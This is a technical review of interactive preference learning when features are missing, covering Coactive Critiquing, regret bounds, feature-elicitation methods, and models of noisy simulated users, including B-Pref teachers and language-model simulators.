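Teso and colleagues state that the test is guaranteed to work if the user makes no errors. For a finite catalogue, we can see why. As long as the test passes, some weights rank all the answers correctly, so by a standard result about perceptrons, only a finite number of updates can occur. The user improves every proposal that is not the best, so the system must eventually either reach the best option or fail the test and ask for another feature. The number of features she cares about is also finite.

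This argument assumes that each critique yields a new feature, which the algorithm does not ensure. Suppose the system shows P first, and the user returns Q. The museum weight becomes −1, and the test passes because a negative weight explains the answer. S and Q now tie, the system shows S, and she returns P. The test fails, so the system asks why P is better than S, but the true answer is "museum", a feature the system already has. This can happen because the test covers the whole record while the question concerns only the latest pair. The contradiction remains in the record, so the system asks again in the next round, and it will learn about "indoor-in-winter" once she returns Q in place of another trip. Although the user has been locally rational throughout, she has had to answer at least one unnecessary question.

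A more serious problem arises when the user makes mistakes. Suppose she replaces S with P and later accidentally replaces P with S. The feature differences in these two answers are exact opposites, so no weights can make both positive, whatever features the system adds. Both pairs stay in the record, so after this one mistake the test fails in every later round and the system asks for a critique each time. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy user can cause this, but report that it did not happen in their experiments.

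A long list of features makes such false alarms less likely, at least early on. With 25 features, as at the start of one of the 2017 tests, the system can find weights that fit any 25 answers, mistaken or correct, if their feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Those answers can therefore depend on a missing feature and still fit, in which case the system doesn't detect that the feature is missing.

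Teso and colleagues also tried a criterion that estimated whether the contradictions were more likely to come from noise or from missing features, but it did no better in their tests. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a graded measure for robots. The robot estimates the rationality parameter $\beta$ together with the weights instead of fixing it. In one example, a person pushes the robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for the distance to the table. No weights explain the push well, so the estimate of $\beta$ is low and the push has little effect on the weights.

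This limits the damage from a missing feature without identifying it. A careless user would also produce a low $\beta$, so the system cannot decide from the estimate alone whether to ask for a critique. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error, in which the robot explains an input fairly well with the features it has and mistakes the effect of the missing one for slight noise. They expect this error to be more common with richer sets of possible objectives, and see no remedy except much more human input.

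Neither method checks whether the system has learned the right weight for a feature already on its list. In the example, the museum weight ends at 0 instead of 2, and the test still passes because it checks only whether some suitable weights exist. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem. It assumes that the robot has all the candidate features and looks for those that a person's demonstrations taught poorly. If every demonstration keeps a coffee cup upright but the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. She then shows how the feature matters but doesn't have to name it, as she would in a critique query.

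### What a missing feature does to the regret bound

When the system lacks a feature, the perceptron receives only part of what the user's answer reveals. Teso and colleagues write $\eta_t$ for the part of the gain in round $t$ that comes from features not on the list, counting any feature added in that round as already on it. This is the sum of the missing contributions:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i\ \text{missing in round}\ t} w^*_i\,\bigl(\phi_i(\bar{x}^t) - \phi_i(x^t)\bigr)$$

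If the user replaces P with Q and the system does not ask for a critique, $\eta_t$ is 3, because the total gain is 1 and the museum feature accounts for −2. If the system asks and she names "indoor-in-winter", $\eta_t$ is 0. It can also be negative, when the returned option is worse than the shown one on the missing features but better on the others by enough to make up for it.

The extended bound on average regret is

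$$\mathrm{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{2R\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\xi_t + \eta_t\bigr)$$

The proof follows the one by Shivaswamy and Joachims, which limits the length of the weight vector. That step requires the proposal to have the highest score under the current weights. In Coactive Critiquing, a critique can add a feature after the system chooses its proposal but before it updates the weights. Because the new feature starts with zero weight, it changes neither the options' scores nor the length of the weight vector, so the proposal still has the highest score. Feature vectors built from the current list of features are parts of the full ones and cannot be longer than $R$, so after $T$ rounds the weight vector still has length at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.

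In the example, the weights just before the second update are (1, 0), so P scores 1 and Q scores 0. If the system gave the new feature a starting weight of 3 because the user has just said it matters, Q would score 3 and that step of the proof would fail. Each feature is added only once, so with a finite number of features and a fixed starting weight, the bound would need additional terms but would still shrink at the same rate.

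The relation to the user's gain does change. Each update now adds to $w^*\cdot w$ only the part of the gain that comes from features on the list, which is the total gain minus $\eta_t$. Summing over the rounds gives

$$w^*\cdot w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u^*(\bar{x}^t) - u^*(x^t)\bigr) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged. It now limits the total gain to $2R\,\|w^*\|\sqrt{T} + \sum_t \eta_t$, which leads to the extended bound.

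If the user eventually names every feature that matters to her, $\eta_t$ is zero from then on. The sum stops growing, and its effect on the average shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, faster than the learning term, so the harm from receiving a critique late fades as $T$ grows.

If the user never names an important feature, the sum may keep growing in proportion to $T$. In the cycle between S and P without critiques, $\eta_t$ alternates between 0 and 3 and averages 1.5. With $\alpha = 2/3$, the slack alternates between 0 and −1/3 and averages −1/6. It is negative when the step from P to Q gains more than the required fraction. The last term of the bound is then (1.5 − 1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 2, which equals the average regret in that cycle. The learning term goes to zero, so the bound approaches 2. It therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement, and none occurs in this cycle.

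Teso and colleagues argue that asking the user for the feature with the largest contribution removes the largest term from $\eta_t$. This is true in the current round, and a feature that contributes less removes a smaller term. In later rounds, the same feature may contribute little or even count against the option she returns, so the feature that best explains one improvement is not necessarily the most useful one to add for the rest of the session. If she names a feature that does not matter to her at all, $\eta_t$ stays the same, but the feature vectors may become longer and loosen the bound. The algorithm has no step for removing such a feature.

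### When the system knows the feature but not what it means

An older approach starts from a different gap in the system's knowledge. A car buyer may say that she wants a safe car, but a parent of small children and a driver of fast cars could have different ideas of safety. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, assume that the system knows such a feature exists and how much the user values it. What the system lacks is her definition in terms of catalogue attributes such as air bags. It also knows the value $r(x)$ that she places on everything else about option $x$. Her utility is

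$$u(x; c) = r(x) + p\,c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if the option meets her definition and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the bonus for meeting it.

To learn the definition, the system asks membership queries such as "Do you consider this car safe?" Each answer eliminates some of the possible definitions and leaves a set $V$. The system then calculates the worst-case loss from recommending option $x$, this time over the remaining definitions instead of over possible utility functions:

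$$\mathrm{MR}(x; V) = \max_{c\,\in\,V}\ \max_{x'}\ \bigl(u(x'; c) - u(x; c)\bigr)$$

It recommends the option for which this maximum regret is smallest.

Suppose the traveller says she likes "cosy" trips, by which she means indoors in winter. The system's model gives a museum a value of 2 and cosiness a value of 3. It includes the fact that cosiness depends on the season and on being indoors, but not how. P is worth 5 if it is cosy and 2 if it isn't, while S and Q are each worth 3 or 0. Recommending P risks a loss of at most 1, whereas recommending Q risks a loss of 5. P is therefore the safer recommendation, and the system asks whether it is cosy. A "yes" would make P the best trip, but she says no. The system then asks about Q, and she says yes. Q is now worth 3 and no other trip can be worth more, so recommending it has a maximum regret of zero. The system can stop asking at this point,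 even though her answers don't establish whether every winter trip is cosy or only the indoor ones.

The main advantage of this approach is that it can stop early. If no car in the buyer's price range has side air bags, and her definition of safety requires them, the rest of the definition is irrelevant. In simulations with 30 yes-or-no attributes, Boutilier and colleagues counted the questions needed to reach a set reduction in maximum regret. Their strategy, which asks about either the current recommendation or the rival that would cause the greatest loss, needed about 5 questions when the bonus was 5% of the highest possible reward and about 25 when it was 50%. A strategy that aimed to learn the full definition needed between nearly 30 and more than 60.

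The follow-up, *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010), also treats the weights and the bonus as unknown, and the system uses pairwise comparisons as well as membership queries. The answers become harder to interpret, because a buyer may prefer one car to another because she considers it safe or for some other reason. If only the first car is safe, her answer implies that its other merits plus the bonus outweigh the merits of the second. If only the second is safe, it implies that the first car's other merits outweigh the second's by more than the bonus. The system can keep a separate inequality for each possibility, or it can ask her with every comparison whether each car is safe.

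The system chooses its next question by splitting the regret between its current recommendation and the worst-case rival into a part due to the weights and a part due to the definition. It asks a comparison query if the weights contribute more and a membership query if the definition does. In simulations with 20 attributes and about 2,100 feasible products, this strategy halved the maximum regret after around 12 questions. The simulated user's actual loss fell much faster, to about 2% of its initial level after 10 questions, and the system found the best product after roughly 30 questions on average. It often recommended a very good product long before it could prove the product was good.

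Maximum regret limits the user's loss from one particular recommendation, and the system can calculate it during the session. The Coactive Critiquing bound of Teso and colleagues instead limits average regret over many rounds, and it contains $w^*$, $\alpha$, $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$, none of which the system knows. However, the maximum-regret guarantee requires the true definition to be among those the system considers and, in these models, every answer to be correct. One wrong "yes" can eliminate the true definition, and the calculated limit may then be false. The coactive bound allows for errors through slack terms, which increase the bound on regret.

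In Coactive Critiquing, the user can introduce a criterion that nobody has mentioned, but she has to supply it in a form the system can compute. In the approach of Boutilier and colleagues, she only has to recognise a safe car when she sees one, but the system must already include safety among her criteria. A buyer who realises during the session that she cares about safety but cannot define it would need both methods.

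### Turning a remark into a feature

Language models can now do some of the work that Teso and colleagues assumed an interface would do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's list of features in response to remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the current features capture the remark. If they don't, it proposes a new one and writes the code to compute it. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

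This judgement replaces the test for contradictions. It needs only one remark, so the robot doesn't have to wait until the person's answers can't be reconciled, and an old mistake doesn't trigger a question in every later round. However, it doesn't prove that a feature is missing, as a failed test does, because it depends on how well the language model understands the person.

FLEX can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices, and remove features that seem irrelevant. In simulated navigation tasks, the researchers scored the learned behaviour from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When a task required only a new feature, FLEX and a method that can only add features both scored 1.00. When it required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other method 0.69. In longer sequences of corrections, the simpler methods performed worse as spurious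 features accumulated. Coactive Critiquing also only adds features, but the perceptron can lower the weight of one that turns out not to matter.

The researchers acknowledge that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A designer is least likely to have listed those preferences in advance, so critiques that reveal them are the most valuable. FLEX also ignores what a remark implies about weights. If someone tells the robot to stay "even further" from the laptop, FLEX checks whether it has a feature for the laptop but does not use the request for more distance.

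Some features are easier to show than to describe. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) summarises an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person guides the robot along a few paths from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, for example, she guides it from above the laptop to somewhere farther away. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each path. She doesn't have to describe the feature, but she must know which feature she wants to teach.

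## How did Coactive Critiquing simulate an imperfect user, and what did the tests show?

Teso and colleagues tested Coactive Critiquing only on simulated users. For each user, a program draws a set of true weights, answers the system's questions and calculates the regret of every proposal. The simulated user can make two kinds of mistakes. She may answer an improvement query with an option slightly worse than the one shown, or a critique query with a minor reason instead of the main one.

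### A user who misjudges small differences

When the system shows option $x$, the simulated user returns the most similar option that looks better to her:

$$\bar{x} = \arg\min_{x' \neq x}\ \|x' - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad (w^*+\varepsilon)\cdot\phi(x') > (w^*+\varepsilon)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Here $\|x'-x\|$ measures how much she changes $x$, and $\varepsilon$ adds to each of her weights a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Teso and colleagues chose the smallest change because a real user would weigh the quality of an improvement against the effort of making it.

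In the trip example, turning S into P keeps the season the same, while turning S into Q changes the season as well as the activities. This user would therefore return P, although Q is the better trip. The noise would almost never affect her answers here, because moving from P to Q raises the utility by 1 and the combined error in the two weights has a standard deviation of only $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.14. She would judge Q to be the worse trip less than once in a trillion times.

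Errors become likely only when the true gain is small. If two options have a feature difference $\Delta$ and a true utility difference $g = w^*\cdot\Delta$, the probability that she misjudges which is better is

$$P(\text{error}) = F\!\left(-\frac{|g|}{0.1\,\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the utility difference matters. Here the number of differing features matters too. If a gain of 0.2 comes from one feature that changes by 1, she misjudges it about 2% of the time. If 25 features change by 1 each and the gains and losses add up to the same 0.2, she misjudges it about 34% of the time.

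Features in the synthetic test take the value −1 or 1, so switching one changes it by 2. This doubles both the gain and the noise, and the error rate depends only on the feature's weight:

| True weight | Gain from the right choice | Chance of misjudging it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1% |

Teso and colleagues drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution. Averaged over such weights, the error rate is $\arctan(0.1)/\pi$, or about 3%. Nearly all the errors come from weights with an absolute value below 0.2, which make up about 16% of all weights.

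That average, which makes the user look almost perfect, applies to a change picked at random. As the proposals get better, fewer of the possible changes are real improvements and more would make things worse. She chooses among whatever looks better to her, so a growing share of her answers are mistakes. We can calculate this for a simplified task with 50 features, each of which she can set independently to −1 or 1. The table shows how many single-feature changes look better to her on average.

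| Features set wrongly in the proposal | Real improvements she notices | Changes that only look better | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 100% |

These figures assume that the wrongly set features have typical weights. The last ones left probably have small weights, which she misjudges more often, so the error share near the best option is likely even higher. When the system shows the best option, at least one change looks better to her about 80% of the time. These mistakes do little harm, however, because they concern features she barely cares about. A mistaken change lowers utility by about 0.12 on average, and the best option has a utility of about 40.

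How much this matters in a test depends on when the test stops. Teso and colleagues let the process end when the user is satisfied, for example when the regret of the current proposal is small enough. A program with access to $w^*$ can calculate the regret exactly and stop as soon as the best option appears, before a mistake by the user can lead to a worse proposal. A real user would have to recognise the best option herself.

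Teso and colleagues describe their simulated user as alpha-informative, and say that she returns a minimal improvement so as not to favour their method. But the smallest change may not bring the smallest gain. A traveller might gain a lot from swapping one activity and only a little from taking a completely different route. The simulation doesn't fix $\alpha$, so the quality of the answers depends on the catalogue. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018) instead set $\alpha$ to 0.2 to generate improvements in a later test on arranging tables in a room.

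### One set of errors per user, or a new set each time?

The 2017 paper does not specify whether the simulation draws $\varepsilon$ once for each user or again at every query. The choice affects what the system can learn and how we should interpret the results.

If the noise is drawn only once, the user's improvements are perfectly consistent. She behaves like someone whose true weights are $w^*+\varepsilon$, and the noise is visible only because the experimenter scores the proposals by $w^*$. More improvement queries cannot correct her errors, since every answer reflects the same ones. In the simplified task with 50 features, a system that learned her apparent preferences perfectly would settle on an option worth about 0.2 less than the best one.

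When the noise is drawn anew for every query, the simulated user can contradict herself, replacing S with P in one round and P with S in a later one. The errors then tend to cancel out over many answers, so a suitable learner could eventually recover $w^*$. At an error rate of 3% per answer, nearly three in four users would make at least one mistake in 41 rounds, the number Coactive Critiquing needed in the synthetic test. The true share would be higher because mistakes become more common near the best option.

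Contradictory answers could have made the system get stuck asking for a critique in every round, but Teso and colleagues report that this never happened. If they drew new errors at every query, this is some evidence that occasional mistakes are harmless in practice. If they drew the errors once per user, mistaken improvements could not have caused the problem, because the weights $w^*+\varepsilon$ on the full list of features always fit all of that user's answers. Dragone and colleagues expect contradictions to be rare because the user edits the option directly.

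### A user who gives a weaker reason

Instead of always naming the feature with the largest contribution, the simulated user names feature $i$ with a probability equal to its share of the total gain:

$$P(\text{name } i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

If the catalogue had a winter trip with a museum and indoor activities, replacing S with it would give contributions of 2 for "museum" and 3 for "indoor-in-winter". She would name "indoor-in-winter" 60% of the time and "museum" 40%, because a feature that contributes more is more likely to come up.

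The formula gives invalid probabilities when some feature counts against the returned option. When Q replaces P, "museum" contributes −2 and "indoor-in-winter" contributes 3. These add up to 1, so the formula assigns the two features probabilities of −2 and 3.

This is common. If an improvement changes $n$ features and their contributions are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative before we know the total, the chance that all of them are positive is $1/2^{n-1}$. Half of the improvements that change two features therefore include a negative contribution, as do 94% of those that change five. A trip of fixed length makes such trade-offs hard to avoid, because more time on one activity leaves less for the others.

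The simulation must therefore follow some further rule, and the 2017 paper doesn't state it. Several rules would produce valid probabilities, with different results for the step from P to Q:

| Rule | "Museum" | "Indoor-in-winter" |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as published | −200% | 300% |
| Drop negative contributions | 0% | 100% |
| Ignore the minus signs | 40% | 60% |
| Use $e^{c_i}$ in place of $c_i$ | 0.7% | 99.3% |

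Ignoring the minus signs would be a poor choice, because the user would often justify the baths by pointing to the museum they lack. Dropping negative contributions seems the most likely option. Dragone and colleagues require a critique to name a feature that contributes positively, and dropping the negative ones meets that requirement whenever such a feature exists.

Sometimes no feature contributes positively. If the user mistakenly replaces P with S, the only contribution is −2, from the museum she gave up. The published formula divides −2 by −2, so she names "museum" with probability 1 as the reason S is better. If the simulation drops negative contributions, she has nothing to name. This problem arises because she judges improvements by $w^*+\varepsilon$ but explains them by $w^*$. Her perceived weight for museums must have been negative when she made the mistake. A consistent simulation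 would also calculate the contributions from the perceived weights.

Another limitation is that the critique model has no setting for the amount of noise. In an improvement query, an experimenter can lower the standard deviation to zero to simulate a perfect user, or raise it to simulate a careless one. In a critique query, the noise depends only on the features' contributions. Even doubling all the weights doesn't change it, because each feature's share of the total stays the same.

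The simulated user can also overlook a large contribution when there are many small ones. If one feature contributes 1.0 to an improvement and fifty others contribute 0.1 each, the total is 6, so she names the main feature only one time in six. The rest of the time, she names a feature that accounts for less than 2% of the gain, which conflicts with the local rationality assumption. A real person might well find it easier to pick out the main reason from fifty trivial ones.

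Adding an exponent would let experimenters adjust how noisy the simulated user is, which the existing model doesn't allow. After dropping the negative contributions, the simulated user could name each feature with a probability proportional to $c_i^{\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the existing model, $\gamma = 0$ makes the user pick at random among the features in favour, and a very large $\gamma$ produces the ideal user. At $\gamma = 2$, the user would name the main feature in this example two times in three.

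### Fifty rectangles on a grid

In the synthetic test, the catalogue of options is the 10,000 points on a 100 by 100 grid. The grid contains 50 rectangles of random size and position. Each rectangle is a feature, with the value 1 for points inside it and −1 for points outside. A user prefers points inside a rectangle if its weight is positive and outside if it is negative. Teso and colleagues drew the weights of 20 users from a standard normal distribution.

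The simulated user improves a point by moving to the nearest one that looks better to her. Fifty rectangles have 100 left and right edges, so on average about one edge falls between neighbouring columns, and each edge spans only part of the grid's height. A single step therefore seldom crosses more than one rectangle's border. When it crosses exactly one, only one feature changes, and she always names that feature. Critiques in this test probably contain little noise, except when every nearby point looks worse and she has to move further away.

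Coactive Critiquing started with two of the 50 features. Teso and colleagues compared it with ordinary coactive learning, which used a fixed share of the features throughout. For each share below 100%, they averaged five runs with different random selections of features.

| Learner | Features | Rounds until median loss reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning, all features | 50 | 11 |
| Coactive Critiquing | 2 at first, about 30 by then | 41 |
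| Coactive learning, random 80% | 40 | never |
| Coactive learning, random 20% to 60% | 10 to 30 | never |

The loss is the regret of the current proposal, whereas the theoretical bound applies to the average regret over all rounds so far, which was still above zero after round 41. A median loss of zero among 20 users means that the system had found the best option for at least 11 of them, but the other nine could still have had a considerable loss.

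Coactive Critiquing overtook the learner with 40 random features after 18 rounds, when it had acquired only 14 features. A critique tends to add a feature that the user cares about and that affects her current choice, while a random selection includes many features that hardly matter and leaves out some that matter.

The claim that the other learners never converged is weaker than it looks, because their losses were averaged over five selections, while Coactive Critiquing had to succeed in only a single run. The average reaches zero only if the loss does so in all five selections, so the learner with 80% of the features may have found the best option in some of its runs. Its higher loss after 18 rounds is better evidence, although one bad selection can also raise that average.

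Dragone and colleagues also found that Coactive Critiquing needed to learn only roughly 60% of the features users cared about to find the best option for most of them. This fits the theory, which gives only an upper bound on regret. A system can leave out a rectangle and still choose the right point if its weight is too small to change which point is best.

### Does the test for contradictions choose the right moments?

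Teso and colleagues used the same grid to examine when the system should ask for critiques. They replaced the test for contradictions with a fixed probability of asking in each round: 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Asking in every round gave the lowest loss. The test for contradictions gave the second lowest, below asking 75% of the time, and required fewer critiques than either.

Dragone and colleagues say that testing for contradictions avoided roughly 25% of the critiques compared with asking every round. Asking at random with 75% probability each round should avoid about the same number, so the test's lower loss must come mostly from better timing. One likely reason is that the test triggers more questions at the start. With two features, most steps on the grid leave both unchanged, so no weights can explain the improvement and the system has to ask. Later, more of the user's answers fit the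 features the system already has. Random timing spreads the same number of questions evenly, which leaves the system without important features for longer.

The saving is still modest. The system needed at least 28 critiques to grow from two features to about 30, so it asked for one in more than two-thirds of the 41 rounds. The user gave roughly 70 improvements and critiques in total, compared with 11 answers when the system knew every feature in advance. Teso and colleagues call knowing every feature in advance unrealistic, and few designers could supply the full list, but the comparison gives some idea of how many extra answers it takes to discover the features by asking.

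### Planning trips in Trentino

The more realistic test used public data on 10 cities and 15 activities in Trentino, in northern Italy. The system had to plan a route of length 10 through some of the cities. Each city has its own activities and overnight cost, travel time is proportional to distance, and a route can visit a city more than once. There are far too many possible routes to list.

Coactive Critiquing began with 25 basic features, which were the time spent in each city and on each activity. Teso and colleagues say it could acquire another 92 through critiques, including total cost, total travel time and the number of different places visited. That makes 117, but they drew the weights of their 20 users from a 127-dimensional distribution and don't explain the difference. They also say that the learner with 60% of the features had about 75, which is closer to 60% of 127 (76) than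 to 60% of 117 (70). The tests therefore probably used 127 features, and the description leaves out ten.

From round 50 onwards, Coactive Critiquing performed about as well as coactive learning with 60% of the features. According to Teso and colleagues, it did so with about 20 acquired features, compared with about 75 for the other learner. The learner with a random 40% of the features started ahead, but Coactive Critiquing passed it at around round 40. Learners with 60% or more converged faster than Coactive Critiquing. In a slightly more favourable 2018 account, Dragone and colleagues report that Coactive Critiquing took roughly as many rounds to converge as the learners with 60% and 80%.

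Comparing 20 features with 75 exaggerates the saving. The 20 must exclude the 25 basic features the system had from the start, so it was using about 45 in total. By the last round it had acquired about 27, bringing the total to 52, nearly the same as the 51 available to the learner given a random 40% of the features. Coactive Critiquing did better than that learner with a similar number of features, which is evidence that choosing features through critiques helps.

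The 2018 account also differs from the earlier one, as it reports that the system used less than 20% of the features it could acquire. Twenty per cent of 92 is about 18, fewer than either the 20 or the 27 reported in 2017. These differences don't change which learner did better, but they make the size of the saving uncertain.

Critiques should also be less reliable here than on the grid. Replacing one activity can change the time spent on two activities, the cost, the travel time and the number of places visited, so the user has many contributions to choose from, some of them negative. Coactive Critiquing still did well, but no run simulated a user who always named the largest contribution, so we cannot tell how much critiques that named smaller ones slowed it down.

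### Noise levels, effort and what users care about

Both tests used a single noise level. The average error rate for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\arctan(\sigma)/\pi$ when weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it rises from 3% at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 15% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. The results therefore cover only users who rarely misjudge a typical change, and they don't show how high the error rate must be to do serious harm.

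More noise could also change which method works best, because it would lead to more contradictory answers and so more critique queries. That might remove the advantage over asking for a critique every round. Errors in improvements may be common, since *POLAR* (2022), a set of learning algorithms for robotics, recommends assuming more noise in users' suggested improvements than in their comparisons.

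Teso and colleagues counted improvement and critique queries separately because they knew of no accepted way to measure the mental effort each requires. This was reasonable, but it leaves the central trade-off unresolved. If naming a reason is much easier than finding a better trip, the critiques add little to the user's work, but if it is as hard, they increased her work on the grid by about two-thirds. Neither test shows which is closer to the truth, because the simulated user answers without effort.

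The tests also drew the weights from a standard normal distribution, so every simulated user cared at least slightly about every feature. Dragone and colleagues say that people often have strong preferences about a few features and are indifferent to the rest. In tests of another method, they set 80% of the weights to zero for some simulated users. Coactive Critiquing might work well for such users, since it would need to acquire far fewer features.

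Features with a true weight of zero would cause trouble for the simulated user, however, because she would perceive their weights as positive half the time and negative the other half. If 40 of the 50 features in the simplified task had zero weight, about 20 worthless changes would look like improvements at any moment, and she would often return one of them. If the system then asked why it was better, all the contributions would be zero, and the critique formula would divide zero by zero.

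Finally, the simulated user can misjudge options, but she searches them perfectly. The simulation finds her improvement by solving an optimisation problem, so she finds the nearest option that looks better even if it is on the far side of the grid or requires a new route through several cities. A person might look at a few alternatives and give up. Dragone and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to take in large options or tell them apart, which would make their answers less reliable. Option size doesn't affect the simulated user in this way, because she always knows the exact features of every trip.

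## What other models of an imperfect user exist, and what if the learner assumes the wrong one?

Teso and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding errors to the weights the user applies when judging each option. Other researchers add errors to the answer, to the utility of each option, or to the user's attention. Most of their work concerns pairwise comparisons in reinforcement learning, where an agent such as a simulated robot learns by trial and error. The user compares short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the utility of a clip is the sum of the rewards the agent earns in it.

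### Flipped answers and noisy utilities

In the simplest model, the user recognises the better option but gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } u(A) > u(B) \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } u(A) < u(B) \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the traveller picks S over Q one time in ten, as often as she picks P over Q, although the first mistake lowers her utility by 3 and the second by only 1. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes a fixed error rate of 10% to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). In the 2017 paper, though, the learner assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right, so the assumed error rate on easy questions is about 5%.

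In beta-noisy choice, the probability of an error depends on what is at stake. The Bradley-Terry model is the version for two options, and for a larger set $C$ it becomes

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\beta u(x)}}{\sum_{x' \in C} e^{\beta u(x')}}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a user choosing among all three trips picks Q 71% of the time, P 26% and S 4%. These figures depend heavily on how many poor options there are. If the catalogue held 100 trips that she valued as little as S, she would pick one of them 78% of the time and Q only 16%. A user with the same $\beta$ can therefore be fairly reliable in comparisons but very unreliable when she has to search a large catalogue for an improvement.

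A third model adds a separate random error to the utility of each option, and the user picks whichever looks better. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $F$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

$$P(\text{error}) = F\!\left(-\frac{|u(A)-u(B)|}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, she gets Q against P wrong 24% of the time and Q against S wrong 1.7% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model at $\beta = 1$, the rates are 27% and 5%. The two models give similar rates because errors drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed relative of the normal, produce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Metz and colleagues add noise to the underlying reward so that mistakes fall mainly on clips of similar value.

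### Teachers that follow a script

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around simulated teachers with specific failings. Earlier work had tested mainly on teachers who never err, so the benchmark is meant to measure how well an algorithm copes with irrational answers. All the teachers come from one program with five settings, and each imperfect teacher differs from an errorless "Oracle" in one setting. The Stoc teacher uses beta-noisy choice with $\beta = 1$, and the Mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers.

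The Myopic teacher pays most attention to the end of a clip. It judges a clip of $H$ steps by

$$\tilde{u} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Take a clip of 50 steps that earns 1 point at each of the first 25 steps and nothing afterwards. Its true value is 25, but the teacher scores it at 0.67. A clip that earns a single point at the very last step scores 1, so the teacher prefers it, and would do so every time.

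Two other teachers sometimes decline to choose. The Skip teacher discards a question if neither clip reaches a minimum reward. The Equal teacher declares a tie if the rewards differ by less than a threshold $\delta$. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, sets out how this threshold follows the agent's progress:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\,\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$$

$T$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return per episode, and $\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$ is 0.1. For clips of 50 steps from episodes of 1,000 steps with an average return of 600, the threshold is 3, a tenth of the average return per clip. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the teacher requires a larger difference between clips.

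None of these teachers gets tired. An experimenter could simulate fatigue by raising $\varepsilon$ during the session. For example, if $\varepsilon$ started at 2% and rose by 0.2 percentage points per question, it would reach 22% after 100 questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single irrationality is likely to match a real person, and say it would be easy to combine several.

They tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robotic manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers and often poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. A wrong model of the user can't explain the poor results with Stoc, because both algorithms assume Bradley-Terry answers, which is exactly how Stoc answers. The Oracle doesn't fit that assumption, yet both algorithms learned better from it. Noise makes learning harder even when the learner has the right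 model of it, because each answer carries less information.

On the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle. Equal may have done better because the learner treats the Oracle's error-free choice between two nearly identical clips as a clear preference. The result for Skip is harder to interpret because this teacher is defined as discarding pairs in which both clips are poor, but the discussion of the results describes it as skipping similar clips.

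### Language models in the user's place

A language model can also play the user if a prompt describes her tastes and asks which option she would choose. This has no utility function built in, so any formula is only an approximate description of how the model behaves. One option is to add a bias $b$ to the utilities in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[\,u(A)-u(B)+b(A)-b(B)\,]}}$$

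Suppose the language model favours longer descriptions, and the long description of the museum trip P adds 1.5 to its apparent utility. At $\beta = 1$, the simulated traveller now picks Q over P only 38% of the time instead of 73%. Asking more often would make the system more certain of the wrong answer. A language model is useful because it can respond to options described in ordinary words, for which nobody has written a reward function. But without a reward function, the experimenter has no $w^*$ with which to calculate regret, and can check the answers only against those of real people or a more trusted model.

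| Model of the user | What it disturbs | Are close calls wrong more often? | Can errors be systematic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of a flip | The answer | No | No, if the chance is below 50% |
| Beta-noisy choice | The choice | Yes | No |
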